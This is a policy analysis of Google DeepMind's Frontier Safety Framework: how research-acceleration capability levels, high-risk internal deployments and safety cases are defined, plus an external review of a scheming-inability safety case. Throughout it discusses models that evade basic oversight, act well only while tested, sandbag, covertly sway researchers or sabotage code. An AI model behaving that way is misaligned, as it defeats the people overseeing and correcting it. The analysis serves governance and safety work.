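A small trial could avoid this if a few researchers achieved enough with the model to accelerate the whole company's progress. That is conceivable, especially if they had a lot of computing power, but Google could hardly count on it.

An invented example shows how long the delay might last. Suppose an index of Google's progress has risen by 1.0 point a month for years. Google gives a new model to all its researchers, and the index begins to rise by 1.5 points a month. The index is noisy, so Google can't tell whether a gap of less than 2 points from the old trend is due to chance. The gap grows by 0.5 points a month, so Google will have used the model widely for about four months before it can detect the change.

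More generally, the delay equals the margin of noise divided by the difference between the new rate and the old one. With the same margin of 2 points, other speed-ups would give these results:

| New monthly rise | Speed-up over the old rate | Months until the change shows | Total rise in the index by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 points | 20% | 10 | 12 points |
| 1.5 points | 50% | 4 | 6 points |
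| 2.0 points | 100% | 2 | 4 points |
| 3.0 points | 200% | 1 | 3 points |

The largest accelerations are the most worrying, and they are also detected soonest. But even in the last row, Google would have made three months' worth of ordinary progress before it detected the acceleration. Showing that an acceleration is substantial can also take longer than showing that it exists. If the cut-off were above 1.5 points a month and the true rate were 2.0, Google would need two months to see that progress had sped up and four to distinguish the new rate from 1.5.

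The example also favors Google by assuming that researchers get the full benefit of the model on the first day, that the old trend is known exactly, and that nothing else changes in the meantime. In practice, people take time to learn a new tool, and a company that deploys a better model may be adding computing power in the same months. Google might also replace the model with a newer one before it finishes measuring the effect of the first.

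The wording of earlier versions of the framework avoided the problem. In version 1.0, Google DeepMind asked whether a model could accelerate research "if deployed widely", a question that only makes sense before wide deployment. Version 2.0 covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, so either a predicted or an observed effect was enough. Neither version required a review before internal use, so the timing did not yet matter. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind added the internal review and removed "can or".

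Google DeepMind never explained the change. Flynn and colleagues say only that it "sharpened" the definitions to identify the critical threats that call for the most rigorous governance. One plausible reason is that a demonstrated effect is harder to dispute than a predicted one. With "can" in the definition, Google might have had to delay a useful model because of a forecast that turned out to be wrong. Google DeepMind may have considered that risk unacceptable, or it may not have noticed how the new wording would interact with the new rule.

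The framework doesn't specify what should happen to a deployment already under way when Google finds that the model has reached the capability level that triggers a review. Under version 2.0, a response plan might put deployment or further development on hold until adequate mitigations were ready. The passages on response plans in versions 3.0 and 3.1 don't mention that option. Google could still withdraw the model from its researchers or let them keep using it during a late review.

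### How Google could act earlier

In practice, Google is unlikely to wait for the speed-up to appear in its figures before deciding that a model has reached the acceleration level. The best evidence is its assessment of Gemini 3 Pro, which it based on tests of what the model could do, not on the argument that an unused model can't have accelerated anything. Having used such tests to conclude that one model had not reached the level, Google can't easily reject them if they indicate that another has.

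Google DeepMind also said that if the evidence and its threat models don't let it rule out that a model has reached a critical capability level, it designates the model as one that "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and applies mitigations accordingly. This is a sensible way to handle uncertain evidence, and it would help with an interval as wide as METR's. But Google DeepMind described it in a report on one model, and applying mitigations is a looser commitment than completing a review before deployment.

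The framework offers some support for acting on a forecast. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind wrote that it determines whether a model "has met or will meet" a critical level and whether the model then needs further mitigations. "Will meet" would cover a model that Google expected to speed up research once people began using it. However, the passage that makes the review a precondition refers only to levels the model "has reached", and version 3.1 drops the words "will meet".

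Alert thresholds are the most developed means of acting early. Google DeepMind sets them "marginally earlier" than the critical levels, and they may draw on expert assessments and other information as well as test results. For the ML research levels, Google DeepMind wrote in version 3.0 that a threshold might be based on the company's own progress instead of test scores. It dropped that sentence in version 3.1, but the broader wording there still permits such a threshold. A model that reaches a threshold gets a response plan, and Google could include a full safety case review in that plan.

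A threshold of this kind has to leave room for the progress made before the next assessment. In version 1.0, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) and every three months of fine-tuning. Later versions specify no interval, and Google schedules its main assessments around external releases.

If scores on the invented index rise by 1.0 point a month and Google DeepMind tests every three months, a threshold 3 points below a critical level gives just enough warning. At 1.5 points a month, a model slightly under the threshold at one test could have a successor about 1.5 points past the critical level by the next. A safety margin based on past progress therefore becomes too small when AI starts to accelerate research, which is the situation the acceleration level is meant to detect. Google DeepMind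 reserves the right to test more often or move the thresholds if progress makes the margin inadequate, but it would first have to notice the change, which may take months.

The automation level avoids the timing problem, since Google can test whether a model can do a team's work before giving it to anyone, but it probably comes too late. Google DeepMind recommends tighter security for it than for the acceleration level, partly because a model at that level could help its owner reach much more powerful systems quickly. There may be a long period between the two levels when models make researchers far more productive but can't yet replace a team. During that period, only the acceleration level could require a review.

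If Google found that its current model had substantially accelerated research, it could reasonably assume that a more capable successor would do the same, and review that successor before deploying it. Only the first model's review would then be late. Google DeepMind counts different versions as the same model if most of their basic abilities come from the same original training run, so evidence from an early version would carry over to later ones. A successor from a new training run counts as a new model, and under the literal definition it would start with no record of use of its own.

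Version 3.1 added a tracked capability level for stealth and situational awareness, a forward-looking trigger of the kind the acceleration level no longer provides. Google DeepMind defines it by whether a model understands its circumstances and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without further mitigations, Google "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control. A model at this level must pass a risk assessment before high-risk internal use, whatever its effect on research speed, but it doesn't need a safety case. The GovAI post describes the level's definition as notably vague.

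Together, these options give Google ample means to act in time, but they don't oblige it to hold the review early. The duty begins when a model reaches a level, which for the acceleration level means after the effect has occurred. Google could close most of this gap by restoring "can or" to the definition. It would then have to rely on imperfect forecasts, but it already does so when it uses benchmark scores to judge how a model will affect research.

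### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, but it applies if the company either observes or expects the acceleration. Anthropic announced on November 10, 2026, in the amended S-1 filing for its stock market listing, that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

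Under Google's wording, expectations about future models would not have been enough to meet the threshold. Five days earlier, METR had published its estimate of a roughly twofold acceleration at Anthropic and attributed most of it to AI. Anthropic could treat its threshold as met without settling whether that estimate was right or whether any particular model had caused the speed-up, but Google would have to settle both questions to show that a model had reached acceleration level 1.

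Expectations can also be wrong or self-serving. A company that doesn't want the obligations can keep its forecasts modest, and outsiders will find it hard to prove that its staff privately expected more. A company can also announce that it expects rapid progress partly to impress investors, and a securities filing is a natural place to do so. Observed acceleration is harder to distort in either direction, but Google's definition loses much of that advantage because it gives no figure for "substantially" and no fixed baseline.

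## Which internal deployments count: from "large-scale" to "high-risk"

Google needs a safety case for only some internal uses of a model at an ML research level. The requirement first covered "large scale" deployments and now covers "high-risk" ones. The new wording could include a high-risk use by three people and exclude a low-risk tool that 30,000 people use every day.

### The meaning of "large scale"

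In version 3.0, Google DeepMind referred to large-scale internal deployment four times but never defined it. That version had no glossary, and Flynn and colleagues added no detail when they announced the rule. Three other passages contain hints about what the term meant.

The closest passage is a remark that "small scale and private deployments may pose substantially less risk" than large-scale or public ones. It appears in a list of factors for the safety case to take into account, so it matters only after someone has decided that a deployment needs a safety case. Google DeepMind used the same sentence in its chapter on misuse, where scale has a fairly clear meaning because every extra outsider with access is another possible attacker. The meaning of scale is less clear inside a company, where every deployment is private.

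Google DeepMind also treats the amount of deployment as a rough measure of risk when it raises concerns about incentives to deploy models more widely, but it gives no unit for that amount.

The third passage, which suggests automated monitoring for "high-stakes internal deployments", uses a different criterion for which internal uses deserve special care. The stakes depend on what could go wrong, which may have little to do with size. In Version 3.0, Google DeepMind tied the review to size and didn't explain how size and stakes were related.

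There are at least five ways to measure the size of an internal deployment:

- Staff with access. This is the easiest figure to collect, and it shows how many people could misuse the model or come to depend on it. But people aren't the only users. Apollo's *AI Behind Closed Doors* includes AI systems among those that may have "privileged access" to an internal model.
- Copies running at once. A thousand copies can produce more work than a small team could ever check.
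- Computing power. This reflects the total amount of work the model does. A simple unit is the copy-hour, which is one copy running for one hour.
- Duration. A longer deployment gives the model more chances to do harm, and gives its users more time to stop checking its work.
- Authority over code and infrastructure. This is what the model can change, and whether a person has to approve the change first. It isn't size in the everyday sense, but it largely determines how much damage one action could do.

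### Five test deployments

Five hypothetical deployments show that the choice of measure matters a great deal. In each one, the model has already reached an ML research level.

- The code assistant: 30,000 engineers use the model for everyday programming. About 3,000 copies run at any moment of the working day, and an engineer approves every change.
- The research assistant: 40 researchers use it to plan experiments and interpret results, with about 80 copies running during working hours. It can read research code but can't change the code or start a training run.
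- The agent team: eight people run 5,000 agents around the clock for 90 days. The agents rewrite training code and start experiments without asking anyone.
- The access-control project: three employees spend six weeks using six copies to build the software that decides who can reach Google's model weights.
- The one-day evaluation: ten testers run 2,000 copies for 24 hours on computers with no connection to anything else.

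Each measure in the table has a cut-off. The cut-offs are invented too, since Google DeepMind has published none. A working day is eight hours, and a working year is 250 days.

| Deployment | 1,000 people or more | 1,000 copies or more | 1 million copy-hours or more | 60 days or more | Authority over training or security systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code assistant | Yes (30,000) | Yes (3,000) | Yes (6 million a year) | Yes (open-ended) | No |
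| Research assistant | No (40) | No (80) | No (160,000 a year) | Yes (open-ended) | No |
| Agent team | No (8) | Yes (5,000) | Yes (10.8 million) | Yes (90) | Yes |
| Access-control project | No (3) | No (6) | No (1,440) | No (42) | Yes |
| One-day evaluation | No (10) | Yes (2,000) | No (48,000) | No (1) | No |

Every deployment is large on at least one of the five measures, but none is large on all of them. Using headcount would include the code assistant but miss the agent team, which does almost twice as much work in a quarter of a year. Counting copies would include both, but also a harmless test. Headcount differs most from authority, because the two deployments with authority over important systems have the fewest people.

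In ordinary English, the code assistant is certainly a large-scale deployment, the agent team probably is, and three people working for six weeks is not. But the software those three people produce controls access to the weights of every model Google owns, and it stays in use long after the project ends.

A deployment's size does affect its risk. Suppose the model does something seriously harmful, and nobody notices, once in every 10 million copy-hours. The code assistant would then cause an average of 0.6 such incidents a year, and the agent team 1.08 in its 90 days. The access-control project would cause 0.000144, or about one chance in 7,000. An incident in the access-control project would have to do about 4,200 times as much damage as one from the code assistant for the project to be as worrying as a year of the code assistant. That is a big multiple, but perhaps a possible one if the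 code assistant's incident is a flaw in an ordinary product that an engineer later finds and fixes.

But a constant rate per hour, though a reasonable assumption for accidents, is a poor one for a model with aims of its own. Such a model might behave perfectly in millions of routine tasks and act on its aims only when it had a chance to achieve them. The access-control project would then account for a much larger share of the danger than of the hours.

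Google DeepMind's threat models give some support to this concern. In its Gemini 3 Pro report, the company expected sabotage of code, research and decisions to be the important routes by which a misaligned model could cause severe harm. In each case, the damage depends heavily on what work the model is doing.

A size test is also hard to apply in practice because deployments grow. A trial with 40 engineers may expand to 400 and then to 4,000 without anyone making a separate decision to deploy the model. Google would have to pick a point at which to stop and hold the review, and version 3.0 didn't specify one. Google DeepMind also didn't explain whether to add deployments together. Thirty teams of 40 people could each count as a small deployment, even though 1,200 people would be using the same model.

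### The change to "high-risk"

Google DeepMind replaced "large scale" with "high-risk" and defined the new term in the glossary of version 3.1. High-risk internal deployments are releases to Google employees for "use cases with the potential to enable severe threat scenarios". The glossary's two examples are building internal security infrastructure and automating machine learning research.

The definition is based on how a model is used and sets no minimum number of people, copies or hours, so a single employee could make a high-risk deployment. Being small no longer exempts a deployment from review, but it may still make the review easier to pass, because Google DeepMind kept the remark about small and private deployments in its list of factors for assessing the remaining risk.

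Google DeepMind does use scale to define risk for external deployments. The same glossary defines "low-risk external deployments" as small-scale, private releases to particular groups or organizations. This makes some sense if the main external danger is misuse, since a private release keeps the model away from most potential attackers. Inside the company, the main concern is what the model itself might do, and limiting the number of users does little to reduce that risk.

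The five test deployments come out differently under the new term:

| Deployment | "Large scale" (version 3.0) | "High-risk" (version 3.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Code assistant | Review | Probably no review, except for work on security or AI research |
| Research assistant | Probably no review | Probably a review |
| Agent team | Probably a review | Review |
| Access-control project | No review | Review |
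| One-day evaluation | Probably no review | Probably no review |

The access-control project and the agent team match the glossary's two examples almost exactly. The evaluation has no use beyond testing the model, and the model can't affect anything outside the test. The evaluation could count if the testers connected the model to Google's live systems to make the test more realistic.

The research assistant is a harder case because it helps people do research rather than replacing them. The definition of automation level 1 includes the word "fully", but the glossary's example doesn't, which suggests that automating part of the work may be enough. This reading fits Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon report, which found that some components of AI research were "getting automated" while humans remained involved. A model that plans experiments and interprets the results has arguably automated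 two such components.

The code assistant is the hardest of the five to classify. Everyday programming isn't much like either example, so a narrow reading of the definition would seem to exclude it. But Google's everyday code runs services that billions of people use, so a hidden flaw could enable a very damaging attack. The words "potential to enable" allow a reading broad enough to cover this, but then almost any programming at Google would be high-risk and the term would exclude very little.

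### What the change gains and loses

The clearest gain is that small groups doing dangerous work now need a review. Their omission from version 3.0 was a serious gap, because a new and very capable model often goes first to a few specialists. The term "high-risk" also fits the ML research levels better. The most obvious internal use for a model that can automate a research team is to automate research, and that use is now high-risk by definition, regardless of the team's size.

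Google can also apply a use test earlier. It usually knows on the first day what a team wants a model for, but it may not know how many people will be using the model six months later. And a department can't avoid the review by dividing one project among many small teams, because each team would still use the model for the same purpose.

The change may leave wide but ordinary use unreviewed. Giving a model at an ML research level to 30,000 engineers would have required a safety case on almost any reading of version 3.0, but Google could reasonably conclude that version 3.1 doesn't require one. Yet one of the main threat models in the Gemini 3 Pro report is "systemic dependence on untrusted systems", in which growing reliance on AI for research and development leaves a company more exposed to a misaligned assistant that subtly subverts the work. This dependence builds up through routine use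 by many people, and no single task need look high-risk.

Uses also change after a deployment begins. If 1% of the 30,000 engineers worked on security infrastructure or training code, that would be 300 people, more than seven times as many as in the research assistant's whole deployment. They might start using the code assistant for that work because it was already on their computers. Kwon and Casper note that employees may also be able to rewrite an internal model's standing instructions or connect it to new tools. Either change could turn an ordinary deployment into a high-risk one without a new release.

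Google could deal with much of this by blocking the assistant from security and training code until a review had approved those uses, and letting everyone else keep using it. The use test would then work quite well. But version 3.1 doesn't require such a block, and without one Google would have to rely on engineers to notice when their own use had become high-risk.

Several parts of the definition are still vague. Google DeepMind doesn't explain how likely or how direct the path to severe harm must be before a use has the "potential to enable" it. It lists only two examples, but others could plausibly include generating training data, designing chips, grading the safety tests of other models, or writing software to detect misbehavior. It is also unclear how much work on security infrastructure counts as "building" it. Fixing one line in an existing access system might not count, although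 designing a new system surely does.

The test is also somewhat circular, because deciding whether a use could enable severe harm requires assessing its risks, which is the purpose of the review. Version 3.1 has the governance function decide whether a risk is acceptable, but not which uses are high-risk in the first place. If a manager decides that a project is ordinary, the project may never reach the governance function. A mistake in that earlier decision is therefore harder to catch than a mistake about acceptable risk, when reviewers at least have an argument to examine.

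### An unlisted change

Version 3.1 includes a list of six changes, and the switch from "large scale" to "high-risk" isn't among them. The April note that Google DeepMind added to the September 2025 announcement mentions the tracked capability levels and the fuller account of risk management, but not the switch. Outside readers seem to have missed it too. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the post by a GovAI member, leaves the new wording out of its own list of changes. Rijo goes through all six official changes and calls three of them editorial, including the new glossary, but the glossary contains the only definition of the term that now determines which internal deployments need a review.

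Google DeepMind may have regarded the new wording as a clarification, or as part of the "more detail" on risk management that its change list did mention, but neither explanation is very satisfying. At least two of the five test deployments count under one of the terms "large scale" and "high-risk" but not the other, and a reader of version 3.0 couldn't have known that Google meant "high-risk" when it wrote "large scale". The change probably makes the rule stronger overall, so there is little reason to suspect that Google was hiding a weaker commitment. But it also removed a duty that would have applied to wide ordinary use, and people who rely on the change list to follow the framework wouldn't know that.

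### The tracked level for stealth and situational awareness

The second extension in version 3.1 covers less capable models. Google DeepMind introduced tracked capability levels for risks of "significant but not severe" harm, and one of these levels brings high-risk internal deployments under review before a model reaches an ML research level.

The level depends on two abilities, situational awareness and stealth. Situational awareness is a model's ability to discover and use relevant details of the setting it is running in, such as whether anyone is monitoring it. Stealth is its ability to get around basic oversight. Because the wording is "cannot rule out", Google has to show that the model couldn't significantly undermine human control, and uncertainty counts toward reaching the level.

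Google DeepMind used nearly the same definition in version 3.0 for "Instrumental Reasoning Level 1", one of two exploratory levels for misalignment. It called that approach illustrative and attached no conditions to it. In version 3.1, it moved the first level into the main framework and attached duties to it. The second level was for models that might undermine human control even while Google monitored their outputs. Version 3.1 has no equivalent, although Google can still consider the chance that a model will evade its safeguards.

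For a model at the tracked level, the duties for internal use work as follows:

1. Google assesses the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after its mitigations. The assessment may draw on the model's abilities, its tendency to misbehave and Google's defenses, and it must take high-risk internal deployments into account.
2. If the risk from internal deployment is unacceptable, Google adds safeguards. The example in version 3.1 is monitoring the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works on a task.
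3. The governance function must find the residual risk acceptable before a high-risk internal deployment takes place.
4. Google repeats the assessment periodically.

At this level, the governance function still makes a decision, but Google hasn't promised to give it a safety case, the structured argument required for a critical capability level.

Suppose the model in the access-control project is good at evading oversight but has reached neither of the ML research levels. The three employees could have gone ahead without any review under version 3.0, but version 3.1 requires the governance function to accept the remaining risk first. This extends the review requirement considerably, because a model could become good at hiding its behavior well before it could replace a research team.

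The duties have two weak points. First, Google DeepMind created tracked levels to catch significant harm, but it defines a high-risk internal deployment by the potential for severe harm. An internal use that could cause significant but not severe harm would therefore fall outside the pre-deployment review.

The other weak point is that Google can accept the risk without relying on its mitigations, if the model is "very unlikely to possess the propensities" that would make significant harm a material risk. This means Google may approve a model because it seems well aligned. But a model at this level, by definition, understands a good deal about its circumstances and can get around basic oversight, so it might recognize a test and behave well until the test is over. Its good behavior is therefore weaker evidence than a less capable model's would be, and the governance function ought to be cautious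 about approvals that rest on it.

It is also hard to tell when a model has reached the level. The GovAI post points out that version 3.1 doesn't make clear which evaluations would decide this, and calls the level arguably the most important tracked one to get right. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind used a relevant set of tests published in 2025 by Phuong and colleagues, with five evaluations of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. It also argued that to cause severe harm through sabotage, a model would need stealth on a par with the best humans but only basic situational awareness. The Gemini 4 Argon report has a separate assessment for the tracked level in its chapter on loss of control. But the framework itself doesn't set a passing score for any of these tests.

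### Open terms or a fixed line

Google DeepMind doesn't explain why it leaves "large scale" and "high-risk" so open to interpretation. It does say that it doesn't fix its mitigations in advance because it can't always anticipate what future models will need. The same argument works for deployments, since two years ago hardly anyone would have thought to write a rule about one team running thousands of research agents.

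Numerical thresholds also go out of date. Suppose Google required a review for deployments of 1,000 or more copies of a model, and a typical team ran 50. If that figure grew fourfold each year, the team would be running 3,200 copies after three years. Ordinary deployments would then need review, and reviewers would spend most of their time on routine cases. A team could also easily avoid review by running 999 copies, or by running fewer copies for longer.

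An open term lets Google decide what it means, in private, at a time when it wants to use the model. Kwon and Casper identify the same problem in the law. They list self-defined scope, where companies set their own thresholds, as one way internal systems can escape regulation, and note that New York's RAISE Act, like California's SB 53, leaves "extensively" undefined. Vague terms also cause trouble inside the company, because an engineer who suspects that a project needs a review can point to a number or an item on a list much more easily than to a phrase about potential threat scenarios.

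A longer list of uses would avoid most of these problems. It wouldn't go out of date as quickly as a number, because control over model weights will matter however many copies Google runs. *AI Behind Closed Doors* recommends a more thorough approach, with written policies on who can use an advanced internal system and under what conditions. Access would be tiered by need and perhaps security clearance, and a dedicated team and an oversight board would enforce the policies. The tiers would help with changes of use, since an engineer with permission for everyday programming would need a different tier to work on security systems. They would also require a lot of administration at a company with tens of thousands of engineers.

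Google could get much of the benefit more simply by combining a list of uses that always need a review with a generous limit on total use for everything else. A list covering work on training code, model weights, access controls and monitoring would require reviews of the agent team and the access-control project. A limit of a million copy-hours a year would require one for the code assistant. The evaluation would be exempt, and the research assistant would remain a matter of judgment. The limit would need regular revision, but because it would only be a backstop, a slightly outdated figure would do less harm than in a rule based on size alone.

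Even without giving a number, Google could publish a dozen examples of internal deployments and say how it would classify each one and why. This would reveal very little about its actual projects. The most useful example would be an everyday code assistant, because Google could plausibly classify it either way and it probably has more users than any other internal deployment.

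## What the safety case must show and who approves it

When an internal deployment needs a review, developers have to build safeguards, test them and argue in writing that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind describes this work in some detail but is much less specific about the approval. It does not give a figure for acceptable risk or name the body that decides.

### From safeguards to approval

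The developers test their safeguards with automated evaluations and red-teaming, and study how the model could cause harm. When a test exposes a weakness, they improve the safeguards and test again.

For the ML research levels, Google DeepMind names four groups of factors that the developers' assessment of the risk may consider:

- Strength of the mitigations. Tests may suggest, for instance, that neither an outside attacker nor the model itself is likely to get around them.
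- Likelihood and consequences of misuse or misalignment. This includes the chance that somebody switches the mitigations off, and the chance that the model becomes more capable after the assessment, as it might with better tools.
- Scope of the deployment, such as its size and whether it is private.
- The model's propensities and record, including how often related incidents have happened and how severe they were.

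The list has no weights and no minimum score. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind described the assessment as "taking into account factors such as" those listed, but in version 3.1 it wrote that the assessment "could take into account" them. Version 3.1 therefore gives slightly less support to a reviewer who objects that a safety case ignores the model's record.

Version 3.1 also changed what the governance function decides. In version 3.0, the assessment took the form of a safety case, and the governance function decided whether that safety case was adequate. Now the developers write a residual risk assessment and add a safety case to it, and the governance function decides whether the residual risk is acceptable, "including a safety case where a CCL has been reached". A reviewer might find large gaps in the safety case but believe, from experience with similar models, that the risk is low.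 Under version 3.0 that reviewer had to refuse, but the looser wording of version 3.1 arguably allows them to approve.

Google DeepMind's commitment to keep a safety case current after approval has weakened since February 2025. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind wrote that the safety case "will be updated" through red-teaming and revised threat models. In versions 3.0 and 3.1, it "may be updated" in response to monitoring, and only material updates go back to the governance function. Neither 3.0 nor 3.1 specifies who decides whether an update is material or when an approval expires.

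### Three kinds of argument

Safety engineers commonly divide a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement the developer wants the reviewer to accept, for example that a deployment is acceptably safe. Evidence means test results, records and other facts. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, usually by splitting a broad claim into narrower ones. Reviewers look for "defeaters", reasons a step in the argument could fail even if all the evidence is accurate.

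For misalignment, the main argument can take three forms:

- Inability: the model lacks some ability that it would need to cause the harm.
- Control: the model might try, but the safeguards would stop it.
- Trustworthiness: the model wouldn't try, because it has no tendency to act that way.

Google DeepMind sketched the first two arguments in version 2.0. A developer could argue that a model was incapable of substantially undermining human control, or that automated monitoring would catch the model if it tried. The developer would have to validate the monitoring with a "control evaluation", a red-teaming exercise that checks whether the safeguards work as well as the safety case requires. Both arguments were supposed to hold even if the model was trying to undermine its developers. The trustworthiness argument drops that assumption, so it depends heavily on how well anybody can measure a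 model's intentions.

An inability argument is hard to make for a model at an ML research level, because the model has already shown that it can speed up research or do a team's work. The argument has to rest on some other missing ability, such as stealth, and it stops holding as models improve. Control arguments can in principle hold for longer, but only if the safeguards keep pace with the model.

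In version 3.1, Google can accept a model at the tracked level based on its propensities alone, while at the ML research levels, propensities are one consideration in judging the mitigations. This suggests that at the ML research levels, trustworthiness can support a safety case but can't replace safeguards. However, Google DeepMind counts alignment training as a safeguard, so a case that relied mostly on the model's alignment training might still qualify.

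### A short safety case for a research assistant

The research assistant from the five test deployments, which advises 40 researchers but can't change code or start a training run, makes a convenient example. Suppose that the model has reached acceleration level 1. A very short safety case might look like this:

| Part | Content | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | For the next six months, this use adds no more than an acceptable amount to the likelihood of severe harm | The four claims below |
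| Access | The model can affect Google's systems only through the advice it gives | Permission records and a penetration test |
| Detection | Researchers would notice seriously bad advice before it did lasting damage | A trial with deliberately flawed advice, plus automated monitoring |
| Propensity | The model is unlikely to give bad advice on purpose | Alignment tests and its record in earlier use |
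| Recovery | Google could withdraw the model and check the affected work in time | Complete logs and a practice withdrawal |

The argument relies mainly on control, with some support from trustworthiness. If the access claim holds, the model can cause harm only through a researcher's decision. The detection claim covers that route. If the propensity and recovery claims also hold, the model is less likely to use that route, and the damage is limited if it does.

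Detection is the weakest step. If testers slipped 60 flawed recommendations into the trial and the researchers caught every one, the true miss rate could still be as high as 5%, at the usual 95% level of confidence (0.95^60 ≈ 0.05). To show that the rate was below 0.1%, the testers would need about 3,000 flawed recommendations with no misses. Even that result would apply only to the kinds of flaw the testers had thought of. People in a trial also tend to be more alert than people who have used a reliable tool every day for five months.

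A safety case can multiply the probabilities of two failures only if the failures are independent. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the model is inclined to mislead the researchers who use it, and a 5% chance that they wouldn't notice. Multiplying gives a combined chance of 0.1%. But a model subtle enough to pass the alignment tests while holding bad intentions is probably also better than average at giving advice that looks sound. If the researchers would never notice such a model's misleading advice, the combined chance is 2%, twenty times higher.

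A good safety case would state this doubt and rely less on the detection claim. For example, Google could require a second team to reproduce any result before it influenced the training of a new model. This would slow deployment but give the governance function a better argument to judge.

### The external review led from Arcadia Impact

Google DeepMind has published one complete safety case that covers internal deployment. It concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro and appears in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, a 2025 paper by Phuong and colleagues that also supplied tests for Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind cites only this paper for its definition of a safety case in versions 3.0 and 3.1, so the paper is the best available guide to what the company means by the term.

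Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) examined the safety case from outside in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. The team worked mainly through the AI Governance Taskforce at Arcadia Impact. Google DeepMind clarified the main claim before the project and had a chance to comment on a draft, but otherwise took little part.

The safety case is an inability argument about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The first premise is that a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, according to its test results. If both premises are true, the model can't cause severe harm by scheming. The argument therefore depends on whether the model really needs both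 abilities and whether the tests can show that one is absent.

The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and examining safety cases that one of them, Robin Bloomfield, had helped develop. It aims for "indefeasible confidence", which means that no credible remaining doubt could change the conclusion. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They first read the case and noted their doubts separately, to avoid influencing each other's first impressions. They then checked the logic of each step, mapped possible routes to harm, weighed the evidence and wrote "counter-cases", structured arguments that the safety case fails.

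Barrett and colleagues found that the safety case leaves several points unclear. They could not tell whether Google had used it to decide on a deployment or meant it only as research. The paper doesn't define severe harm, so they adopted their own threshold of roughly $1 billion in losses, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. "Internal deployment" could mean use within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether "the model" included the tools, memory and software around it.

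The reviewers also challenged the premise that a model would need exceptional stealth to do severe harm. Google DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight has been enough to stop all but the most skilled employees from doing such harm. The reviewers cited two accidents in which nobody was hiding anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, bad code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent unintended orders for 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

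These examples are useful but limited evidence. Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, and neither accident comes close to Google DeepMind's much higher standard of significantly harming humanity. Accidents of this kind are also obvious within hours, which gives people a chance to respond. But the CrowdStrike case shows that privileged access can matter more than stealth, so for an internal deployment, the model's permissions are as important as its test scores.

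The reviewers' criticism of the tests is more damaging. They found that nine of the eleven situational awareness evaluations tested essentially the same ability, leaving about three distinct tests. They judged that two of the five stealth evaluations meaningfully supported the case and two were weak evidence against it. They concluded that the results moderately supported the narrow claim that the model did poorly on these tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use. The paper also couldn't rule out sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test.

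According to the review, models in Google DeepMind's own tests swayed human decisions without detection between 35% and 56% of the time. The tasks were artificial, and the participants weren't necessarily experts in them. Still, a safety case for the research assistant that relies on researchers noticing bad advice would have to explain why they would do so much better than the participants did.

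Barrett and colleagues set a very high standard. They note that for systems capable of severe harm, engineers typically have to demonstrate failure probabilities of around one in a billion, and that no known method can do this by testing a system only from the outside. By the arithmetic used above, demonstrating that rate would take about three billion trials without a failure. No current AI model could meet that standard, and they accept that the gaps in the safety case reflect the state of the field rather than a fault specific to Google DeepMind. They also praise the case as unusually explicit and acknowledge that supporting documents may exist inside the company. But they assessed it as though a deployment depended on it, as deployments do under Google's rule.

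They based their recommendations on what they couldn't find. A developer should state which decision a safety case supports, exactly which system it covers, and who will use that system and with what permissions. The developer should also set a target for the remaining risk, identify the weakest parts of the argument, and list the changes that would invalidate it. The organization should be listed as the author, because it is responsible for the decision and because criticism is easier to give and receive when it isn't aimed at named employees. Reviewers should try to prove that the system isn't safe, to counter the writers' natural wish to believe that it is.

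One round of the exercise took about four person-months, which would be roughly three weeks' work for six people working full time. A real review would probably need several rounds of questions and answers. That is a significant delay for a company in a hurry, but the developer could shorten it considerably by supplying the missing information at the start.

### What counts as an acceptable level

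In version 3.1, Google DeepMind considers the mitigations adequate if the evidence suggests that the increase in the likelihood of harm from the proposed deployment "has been reduced to an acceptable level". According to the glossary, the capability levels determine what is acceptable, but those levels describe what a model can do and don't specify how much risk is tolerable.

The missing figure matters because severe harm covers such a wide range. Suppose safeguards cut the yearly chance of severe harm by 99%, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. The expected toll is then one death every ten years if the harm would kill 1,000 people, but 100 deaths every year if it would kill a million. A sensible reviewer could accept only the first risk, even though the safeguards reduced both by the same proportion.

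Judging each deployment separately can also obscure the total risk. If Google approved 20 deployments in a year, and each independently carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of severe harm, the total chance would be about 2%. A governance function could find each one acceptable without anyone deciding that 2% was acceptable. Version 3.0 did not tie the increase in likelihood of severe harm to "the proposed deployment", so it left more room to consider the total.

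Even a rough numerical target for acceptable risk would help, if only because developers would have to set it before they saw the evidence. Without one, it is easy to conclude that whatever risk remains after a lot of hard work must be acceptable. There is still a fair case against publishing a number, because nobody can measure a 1 in 10,000 chance of an event that has never happened, and a precise target could encourage equally precise but meaningless estimates.

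Google DeepMind also wants mitigations to be proportionate to the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". The governance function can therefore weigh what Google would lose by limiting or delaying a deployment. All safety decisions involve this kind of balance, but here the company would receive much of the benefit of faster research, while people outside it would bear most of a severe harm. That is a good reason for someone outside the company to have a say in how the two are balanced.

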